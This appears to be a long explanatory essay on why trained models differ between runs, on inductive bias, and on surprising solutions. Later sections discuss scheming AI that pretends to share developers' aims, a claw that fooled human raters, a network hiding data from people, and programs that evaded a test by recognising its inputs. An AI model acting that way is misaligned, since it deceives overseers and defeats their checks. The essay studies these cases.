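D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in systems closer to practical use. They trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger one, BiT, 30 times from a single pre-trained copy, varying the seed and the starting weights. They tested all the networks on ordinary held-out pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The harder tests used distorted ImageNet pictures and pictures from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between runs, in percentage points. Roughly two thirds of runs usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.

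| Test pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Scores varied between copies of ResNet-50 more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and about three times as much on pictures with altered brightness. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones, so a programmer could not find the copy that handled distortion best by picking the one with the best test result.

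The medical examples matter more but involve far fewer runs. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. They performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but varied more on images from a fifth type. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the extra variation and found this unlikely (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more on some skin types than on others. This evidence is weaker because sampling noise could easily account for the difference on one of the two skin types that stood out, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

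In the larger language experiment, the researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. In some models these ratings followed the real proportion of women in each profession fairly closely (a correlation of 0.7), while in others the link was much weaker (0.3). The objective specified nothing about gender and professions, and the task's usual score would not have revealed the difference.

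Linear models can be underspecified too. The same paper includes 1,000 linear formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a formula can use one or another with almost no effect on its accuracy. The 1,000 formulas used different variants but predicted about equally well for the mostly British population that supplied the data. Their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and it was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the British group (rank correlation 0.135).

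### How much of the variation is real?

Some apparent differences between runs come from the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Jordan trained it 60,000 times with different seeds at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst, a gap large enough to look like a real improvement in a research paper.

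Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves to check whether the highest-scoring runs were really better. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. He estimated that with unlimited test pictures from the same source, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.03 points, and he found nearly the same figure for ImageNet. Networks trained from different seeds were therefore almost equally accurate on new pictures of the same kind.

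The networks still made different mistakes. One test picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 22.0% of runs should get both right (0.362 × 0.607), and 21.8% did. The same was true of nearly all pairs of pictures. A run's result on each difficult picture is in effect a separate toss of a weighted coin. A programmer can therefore predict the total number of errors very accurately without knowing which pictures the network will get wrong.

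A tiny change in the starting parameters can change which mistakes a trained model makes. Summers and Dinneen altered a single bit in those parameters and found as much disagreement between runs as when they used an entirely new seed. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, although it depended on how long training lasted. By contrast, a regularised linear classifier showed almost no variation between runs on the same pictures, because its loss has only one lowest point and every run ends up there.

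Jordan found two exceptions to the near-equality of seeds. One was unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a small task, the real standard deviation in accuracy was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller version. The other was a change in the source of the test pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches, more than seven times the figure for photographs. Jordan did not know why, but his result fits what D'Amour and colleagues found. The variation on sketches was still far smaller than the spread McCoy and colleagues saw in swapped sentences.

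### Language models trained from scratch

Most of the language experiments above start from an already trained model and repeat only the last stage of training. Repeating the whole training takes much more computation, so there is less evidence about it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 complete training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed controlled the starting parameters and how the training text was shuffled and divided.

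Much of what the researchers measured barely depended on the seed. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and improved at similar points in training. Simple classifiers trained to read information such as parts of speech or a text's topic from the models' internal numbers also worked about equally well whatever the seed. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, stood out. Their loss jumped during training and they finished with lower accuracy.

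Individual answers were less stable. For multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5 on the tests they highlight. If each question has four equally popular options, two models with that kappa choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Their measures of gender bias also differed a good deal between seeds. The researchers suspect that this came from unreliable tests of bias rather than real differences between the models. The same doubt could apply to other studies that measure bias with a handful of sentence templates. However, D'Amour and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same version of BERT tended to resemble one another, which noise alone would not explain.

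A multiple-choice answer doesn't show how much probability the model gave it. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), using five of the ten Pythia runs at each size. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more.

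The models did not simply become more alike as they improved:

- For about the first 16 steps, every model gave nearly the same probability to every token, so differences were small.
- Up to about step 256, the models learned how common each token is and quickly became more alike.
- Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the preceding text, and quickly grew apart even though all of them were still getting better at prediction.
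- After that they slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

Agreement also depended on the word. Models with different seeds came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they began. This resembles the robot's landing, since the training text contains a great many examples of "of" and very few of any particular rare word.

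Larger models converge faster, which is the best evidence that the problem might shrink as systems grow. But this evidence comes from the Pythia runs, which used models of at most 410 million parameters, and commercial models have billions. The trend may well continue, but these runs can't confirm it. The largest repeated training that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model by Madaan and colleagues, who did not release the models. Agreement on ordinary text also doesn't show that large models would agree on unfamiliar inputs. BiT was much larger and more accurate than ResNet-50, but its copies still varied far more on distorted pictures than on ordinary ones.

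### Which properties depend on the seed?

More recent experiments help to separate what a training recipe fixes from what it leaves open. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training when Pythia models with 160 million parameters temporarily do worse than chance on a task involving a repeated name. All nine runs examined went through this stage, whether the researchers had changed the overall seed, the order of the data or the starting parameters. Replacing the repeated name with a different one reduced the problem in every run. But accuracy at the lowest point varied between runs, from 14.7% or less to 36.3% or more. Someone who had seen a few of these runs could predict that accuracy would also dip in the next one, but not how far it would fall.

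The seed can also determine whether training works at all. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary recipe for a small language model. Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three reached 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Three of these eight runs failed, compared with two of fifty for the Pythia models, so the risk evidently varies between recipes. Failures like these are at least easy to notice, because they show up in the ordinary score.

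The method of fine-tuning also affects how much results vary between runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of a standard method scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on a set of trivia questions, while four runs of a more elaborate method scored between 66.5% and 69.9%. The comparison is rough because there were so few runs, but a programmer who had tested only the standard method would have underestimated how much the other method's scores could vary.

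In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to write out their reasoning in Greek. After weeks of comparing different training data, they repeated one recipe with three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, but their accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured, and they calculated that they would need about eleven runs of each recipe to detect even their largest effect reliably. Three runs are too few to show how often the bad result would occur, but they do show that a developer could have relied on the language of the reasoning while misjudging the accuracy by several points.

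Across these studies, the seed matters least for broad averages on familiar inputs and for behaviour that the training examples demonstrate repeatedly. It matters more for single answers to difficult questions, for rare words and for unfamiliar inputs. Even when models score alike, some traces of their starting points may survive. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) cites research in which language models retained "fingerprints" of their seeds.

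All these experiments probably understate how many solutions the data allow. A new seed gives the optimiser a new starting point, but the optimiser may still reach similar solutions and miss other good ones. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their own method conservative. Teney and colleagues found that different starting points did not always produce substantially different models, so they added a penalty to the objective that pushed models trained together to rely on different features. In a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

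## What decides which solution the optimiser returns?

When several solutions fit the data equally well, something other than fit determines which one training returns. For the simplest learning systems, a programmer can work out exactly what that is.

### Inferring prices from receipts

Suppose a café doesn't display its prices, and someone tries to infer them from three receipts that show only what each customer ordered and paid. One coffee and two cakes cost 5. Two coffees and one cake cost 7. One coffee and one cake cost 5.10, because that customer left a tip. No pair of prices fits all three receipts exactly. *Linear regression* chooses the coffee price w₁ and the cake price w₂ that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

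(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + (2w₁ + w₂ − 7)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 5.1)²

At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to each price is zero, which gives two equations:

6w₁ + 5w₂ = 24.1

5w₁ + 6w₂ = 22.1

Their only solution is 3.10 for a coffee and 1.10 for a cake. Gradient descent reaches these prices from any starting point if its steps are small enough, so the programmer can know which solution the optimiser will return before she runs it. The same method works for any number of prices, as long as there are enough receipts that aren't multiples or combinations of one another.

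Now suppose we have only the first receipt. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and any pair of prices with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 makes it zero. The derivative for the cake price is always twice the derivative for the coffee price, because the customer bought twice as many cakes as coffees. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the cake price by twice as much. Starting from (0, 0), the prices rise to (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), they rise to (3.4, 0.8). Both pairs fit the receipt, but they give different totals for two coffees and a cake.

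The solution depends on the optimiser's update rule and how the programmer records the order, as well as on the starting point. An optimiser that always moves both prices by equal amounts would return equal prices from (0, 0). The result also changes if the programmer records the same purchase as one coffee and four half-cakes.

| Method | Coffee | Cake | Two coffees and a cake |
|---|---|---|---|
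| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | 3.40 | 0.80 | 7.60 |
| Equal changes to both prices, from (0, 0) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), counting half-cakes | 0.29 | 2.35 | 2.94 |

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method select some candidates over others that fit the data equally well. In this example, gradient descent returns the fitting prices nearest to its starting point. From (0, 0), it returns the fitting prices with the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss contains no term that rewards small prices. These are (1, 2), with a sum of 1² + 2² = 5, compared with 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8).

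Small prices are not especially likely to be correct either. The lost second receipt showed that two coffees and a cake cost 7, so the start at (3, 0) gave the better prediction, but only because 3 happened to be close to the real price of a coffee.

The single receipt doesn't determine the prices, but anyone who knows the starting point, the optimiser and the units can calculate all four rows of the table in advance. So when several solutions fit the data equally well, the returned solution is unpredictable only if the programmer doesn't know the inductive bias or can't work out its consequences, as is usually the case with neural networks.

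### Why random networks favour simple behaviour

One source of bias is that many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, a robot with only a front sensor might stop if (weight × front) + constant is zero or more. It can behave in four ways: always stop, always go, stop only for obstacles, or stop only when the road is clear. If the programmer draws the weight and the constant at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always stop" and "always go" each come up in 3/8 of draws, and the two behaviours that depend on the sensor come up in 1/8 each. The constant is added to the score both with and without an obstacle, so the two scores tend to have the same sign.

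Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the same effect in a real network. It had seven on/off inputs, two layers of 40 intermediate sums and one on/off output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers drew random parameters up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

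Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The curve that fitted the counts implies that the most common function accounts for about one draw in 89 and is about 10^39 times as likely as the least common. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made very little difference.

The common functions were simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination of inputs, and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. This measure, based on an idea from file compression, is low when much of a string repeats earlier stretches, as 010101… does. All the common functions scored low. They also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that seldom changed when one input changed. But these measures agreed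 only roughly, and Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which of them best captures the regularities of real problems.

A preference for simple functions helps only if the correct function is simple. When the researchers trained the network to reproduce more complex functions, it made more errors on examples outside its training data.

### Does training favour the same solutions?

Nobody builds a useful network by drawing random parameters, so the bias in random networks matters only if it survives training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step.)

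They compared the probability that training returns a particular function with the probability of getting that function by drawing random parameters and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. Suppose the one-sensor robot's only recording shows the operator stopping for a wall. Two behaviours fit that recording, "always stop" and "stop only for obstacles". Random draws produce "always stop" three times as often as "stop only for obstacles", so the second probability is 3/4 for "always stop".

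To estimate the first probability, the researchers typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment and counted the results. Each task had two possible answers, and the data included pictures of digits and clothes, film reviews and radar signals. They could not estimate the second probability by sampling random networks and counting, because almost none fit the data, so they used a mathematical approximation based on very wide networks.

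For several network designs and several versions of gradient descent, the probability that training returned a given function closely matched the probability of getting that function by drawing parameters at random. Among functions that fitted the training data perfectly, the probability under random drawing varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The few likely functions were simple and made few errors, and training usually returned one of them. Mingard and colleagues concluded that this bias comes mainly from how a network's design turns parameters into functions. Changing the optimiser made slight but measurable differences, and adding a common component to an image network made its most accurate function more likely.

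This is good evidence that gradient descent is more likely to find some of the functions that fit than others. However, the experiments counted two networks as having the same function if they gave the same answers on a particular test set. Two such networks could still differ on unfamiliar pictures, as BERT models with almost equal test scores did on sentences with the subject and object swapped. The agreement between the two probabilities therefore helps to explain good results on held-out tests, but we can infer little from it about behaviour elsewhere.

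### How general is the bias towards simplicity?

The preference for simple functions depends on the network's design and its starting parameters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that it holds for a wide range of starting parameters, but begins to disappear in deep networks with certain nonlinear steps when the random starting weights are large enough. Networks that replace negative values with zero don't lose this preference in the same way.

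In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) compared random networks built from different components and found that the preference for simplicity depended on popular choices such as that same nonlinear step. With other components, they could build networks biased towards functions of almost any complexity. This fits the finding that the network's design matters more than the optimiser, but it also means that the preference for simple functions is a property of commonly used designs rather than of all networks.

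In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the preference for simple solutions is always useful. They built datasets in which a simple feature and a more complex one both predicted the answer. The trained networks relied on the simple feature and ignored the other, even when using both would have made them more reliable. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* accepts that this may be a problem but treats it as a secondary effect, because the paper is mainly about why networks work on new examples at all. Secondary effects may still be what matters to a programmer who wants to know *which* working solution she will get.

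### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks may give the same answers but calculate them differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to add numbers on a clock face with 113 positions. They worked out its method from its parameters. The network placed the numbers around several circles and used trigonometric identities to add their angles, like turning a clock hand to 9 and then on by five hours. Each circle had its own frequency, which set how far apart consecutive numbers were around it. When the researchers removed the frequencies used in this explanation, the network could no longer add, while removing the others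 did little harm. Networks trained from other random seeds used the same general method with different frequencies.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports another method that transformers learn for modular addition. This method also places the numbers around circles, but instead of adding angles, it takes the point halfway between the two numbers.

On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. The point halfway between 1 and 1 is 1, directly opposite 7. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and the halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 2 is also on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the clock face like a pizza. The network can find the answer from the line that the halfway point is on.

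This method fails for numbers exactly opposite each other on the clock. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. A clock with an odd number of positions has no exact opposites, but some pairs are still nearly opposite. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle will usually not be on another.

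Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their networks and the strength of attention, the mechanism that sets how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock method, while those that averaged the two inputs learned the Pizza method. Between these extremes, the method changed abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel.

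The researchers told the methods apart with two measurements that followed from the geometry. The first was whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It does in the Pizza method, because the halfway point between the numbers gets closer to the centre as they approach opposite sides, but not in the Clock method. The second compared how the output responds to small changes in the network's representation of each number. The Pizza method uses only the average of the two representations, so it responds equally to the same change in either, but the Clock method generally does not.

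After seeing a few successful runs, the programmer could have predicted perfect addition in both cases without knowing which method the network would use. The method doesn't matter if she only needs the sum, but it does if she wants to understand or modify the network, because an explanation that is right for one network may be wrong for another that gives identical answers. The choice of method depended heavily on a design decision that she controlled, so it was not pure chance.

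### Structure that recurs between runs

Other studies have found that separately trained networks develop similar internal structures. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four copies of a three-million-parameter language model, each trained from different starting parameters and with the training text in a different order. Each copy had sixteen attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

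The researchers estimated how strongly each head promoted or suppressed each of many tokens as a prediction in its context. They reduced the resulting sixteen numbers per token to a position on a map. Tokens of the same kind, such as numbers, spaces or the beginnings of words, tended to appear in the same part of the map in all four copies. The maps also developed similarly during training, with a region forming for tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as "cat" after "the cat … the".

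Wang and colleagues report some differences between the copies, and four runs of a very small model are limited evidence. The comparison also relies largely on how similar the maps look. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every run produces an unrelated solution. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found a comparable result with a different method. When they described each input by its similarity to a shared set of examples, part of one network could work with another network's internal representations without further training.

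These findings are compatible with the two methods of modular addition, because Wang and colleagues varied the seed but kept the design and the source of the text fixed, whereas Zhong and colleagues changed the design. Even so, Clock and Pizza networks both arrange numbers in circles. A programmer who has studied several runs can therefore expect some features to recur in the next one, though the details and sometimes the method may differ.

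### Are there more bad solutions than good ones?

Some people argue that training is likely to return an unwanted solution simply because most solutions that fit the data are unwanted. This is a *counting argument*, and the best-known dispute about it concerns the goals of future AI systems.

A page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red to explain why AI systems might not pursue their training targets. The AI might end up preferring smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely acquire many such preferences, and that its behaviour in new circumstances would depend on which ones.

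Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a report on AI systems that might only pretend to share their developers' aims, sets out a more explicit version. A system with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training if doing so helped it pursue that goal later, whereas a system that doesn't pretend needs fairly specific goals to behave well. There are therefore "more" pretenders that score well, so we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a pretender are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

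Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million problems in adding two four-digit numbers, which have 19,999 possible sums. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits the 992 examples, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each remaining problem right. In reality, such networks learn to add numbers they have not seen.

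Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right but do badly on new ones. In one experiment, these networks were almost perfectly accurate in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%. The hypothesis class therefore contains bad solutions, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training finds good ones. The bad networks' parameters were often close to those of networks that worked well, so ordinary gradient descent could have returned something like them but didn't.

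This reply refutes any argument that treats all fitting functions as equally likely. Counting may still be useful, because the result depends on what people count. For example, the one-sensor robot's only recording shows the operator stopping for a wall, and we want to know whether the trained robot will also stop on a clear road.

| What determines the odds | Chance that it also stops on a clear road |
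|---|---|
| Counting the behaviours that fit | 50% |
| Counting random parameter settings that fit | 75% |
| Gradient descent, starting values with standard deviation 0.1 | almost 100% |
| Gradient descent, standard deviation 1 | 76% |
| Gradient descent, standard deviation 3 | 59% |

In the last three rows, gradient descent raises or lowers the weight and the constant by equal amounts until the score for the wall is exactly 1. If both start near zero, both end near 0.5, and the positive constant makes the robot stop on a clear road. Larger starting values can leave the constant negative. Only these rows describe what training does, and nobody could work them out by counting alone.

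*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Picking the line's endpoints at random gives a probability of 1/3, picking its distance from the centre gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint gives 1/4, so "random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the procedure.

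In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument about AI goals to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of drawing them at random, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges argues that developers similarly start from existing systems and train on data full of information about people. This is a sound objection to inferring failure from the number of possible solutions. But evolution also shows that a search can be far from random and still produce things nobody would have chosen, so the comparison gives little reason to expect the optimiser to return the solution a developer wants.

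Defenders of counting arguments say they never meant to give every function equal weight. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, says the essay by Belrose and Pope makes a "subtle but basic mathematical mistake" about simplicity and counting. One commenter on the essay calls simplicity arguments and counting arguments "two sides of the same coin". For example, suppose a program has 1,000 bits of storage. A rule that needs 200 bits leaves 800 free, so 2^800 versions of the program contain it. A table of memorised answers that needs 900 bits leaves 100 free, so only 2^100 versions contain it. Counting programs this way favours the simple rule and correctly predicts that networks will learn it.

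The example of addition doesn't refute the corrected argument, but this version is harder to make than the original seemed. Someone has to show that unwanted solutions remain likely after weighting each one by the bias of the actual training method, not just that they are numerous. Another reader in the same discussion asks what the counting still contributes once this weighting is included. Neither side has calculated these weighted likelihoods for the goals of future AI systems.

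Belrose and Pope support their rejection of the argument better than their estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. For the estimate, they cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, and they argue that pretending would require abrupt changes in behaviour. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from a broad tendency to a particular kind of system that nobody has measured in this way. They also acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns in the training data will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations.

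A bias towards simple solutions narrows the candidates, but programmers cannot use it to predict which solution the optimiser will return if nobody can state the bias precisely. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are "problematically vague", both about what simplicity means and about how gradient descent is supposed to select for it. The experiments on random networks used several measures of simplicity that only partly agreed. If two solutions fit the data and each is simpler by a different measure, knowing that networks prefer simple solutions is not enough to predict which one they will learn.

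Knowing the bias also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the one-sensor robot, "always stop" is the simplest behaviour that fits the recording, but it is useless because the robot would never move. One recording of the operator driving on a clear road would rule it out. "Stop only for obstacles" would then be the only behaviour that fits, regardless of how the alternatives were counted.

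## In what ways do returned solutions surprise their makers?

A robot that learned from one recording of an operator stopping would never move, for reasons that are easy to see. Researchers have been similarly surprised by systems they designed much more carefully, and two papers collect their accounts. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, selected 32 stories about *evolutionary algorithms*, optimisers that keep a population of candidates and repeatedly copy the best ones with small random changes. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, added 26 from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented.

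Most of these surprises have one or more of four causes. The objective may differ from what the researchers wanted, the environment may allow something they never imagined, or the training data may fit a rule other than the intended one. The solution may also be better than any the researchers knew.

### The objective differs from the intention

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the *agent*) acts and receives a numerical reward, and the optimiser adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the game's score, which is earned by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high-scoring boat would finish the race.

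In a boat-racing game, training produced a boat that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The problem was therefore obvious only from the boat's driving, not from its score. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout of targets would probably have prevented the circling. If so, nobody could have predicted it from the objective alone. They would also have needed to know where the targets were and that they reappeared.

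In *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, a solution scores well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. A person can see that a burning boat is not winning a race, so an obvious remedy is to have people judge the behaviour directly.

One team used human feedback to train a robot claw to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The system estimated a reward from these choices, and the optimiser trained the claw to maximise it. The researchers assumed that the viewer could tell whether the claw was holding the object, but the viewer saw it from only one angle. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so.

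The claw's program could produce what looks like deliberate deception without any information about the viewer. If clips in which the claw and the object happened to line up won more comparisons, the optimiser would make such movements more common. The objective rewarded looking successful, which the researchers had assumed would be the same as succeeding. They dealt with this case by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

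Specification gaming can also happen without trial and error. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, a network that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Its objective required the final photograph to match the original, so that it would learn how roofs and streets correspond to shapes on a map. A plain map does not contain enough detail to reconstruct a photograph, so the network encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. One clue was that black dots on a roof reappeared in the final photograph even though the map showed only plain grey there.

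### The environment permits something nobody imagined

In a standard test for learning methods, a simulated humanoid robot has to move forward as fast as possible. A trial normally ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues removed this limit to see what their method would find. It searched for many different gaits and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the robot could not move forward with its feet hardly ever touching the ground. But it learned to do so by immediately falling over and pushing itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

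Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. They rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it. In an early version, the playground had no edge and the hiders had a head start, so they grabbed a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it.

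Agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulator learned the kind of tactics the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. Later, seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" on them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not standing on the ground. Hiders also learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, where the seekers could not use them. The same objective produced both the blocked doorways and the surfing because it rewarded tactics that worked, including those that exploited faults in the simulator.

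An optimiser that works with physical equipment has even more to exploit. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which usually set the frequency, to force an unusual design. The objective rewarded circuits for producing any signal, getting close to the target frequency and keeping it steady over a sample of two milliseconds, or 50 cycles.

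One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The researchers discovered that the circuit was acting as a radio receiver. It used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating a wave itself. Those signals were steady enough over the short sample to earn a good score.

Lehman and colleagues describe another evolved circuit, by Adrian Thompson, that could tell two frequencies apart perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory. It performed worse when he disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, so evolved circuits, like neural networks, can evidently be hard to understand.

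### The data fit more than one rule

Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, although anyone watching it in training would naturally have assumed that it had learned to go to the coin.

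The objective in CoinRun was correct, unlike the one for the boat. But going to the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, just as reaching doors and reaching red things did in the imaginary maze of Hubinger and colleagues. A held-out test could not have revealed the difference. This problem is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

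Lehman and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity that researchers created by accident. The researchers were evolving neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The answers changed every generation, so evolution could not build them in. They assumed that a network would have to sense each object and remember what happened when it ate a similar one.

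Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers found that they had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get a perfect score by eating every second object without identifying it. They solved the problem by randomising the order. With equal numbers of food and poison items, eating every second object would then be right only about half the time.

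In a third case, the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to pass it by not copying themselves when they received those inputs.

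Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying speeds still rose. Some programs now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment.

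### The solution is better than anything its makers knew

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a *shoulder hit*, a diagonal approach to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

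AlphaGo's makers couldn't immediately tell whether the move was good. Marc Lanctot, who was watching at DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that he and his co-workers were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would turn out. AlphaGo won, and the stone proved to be part of a strong position in the middle of the board.

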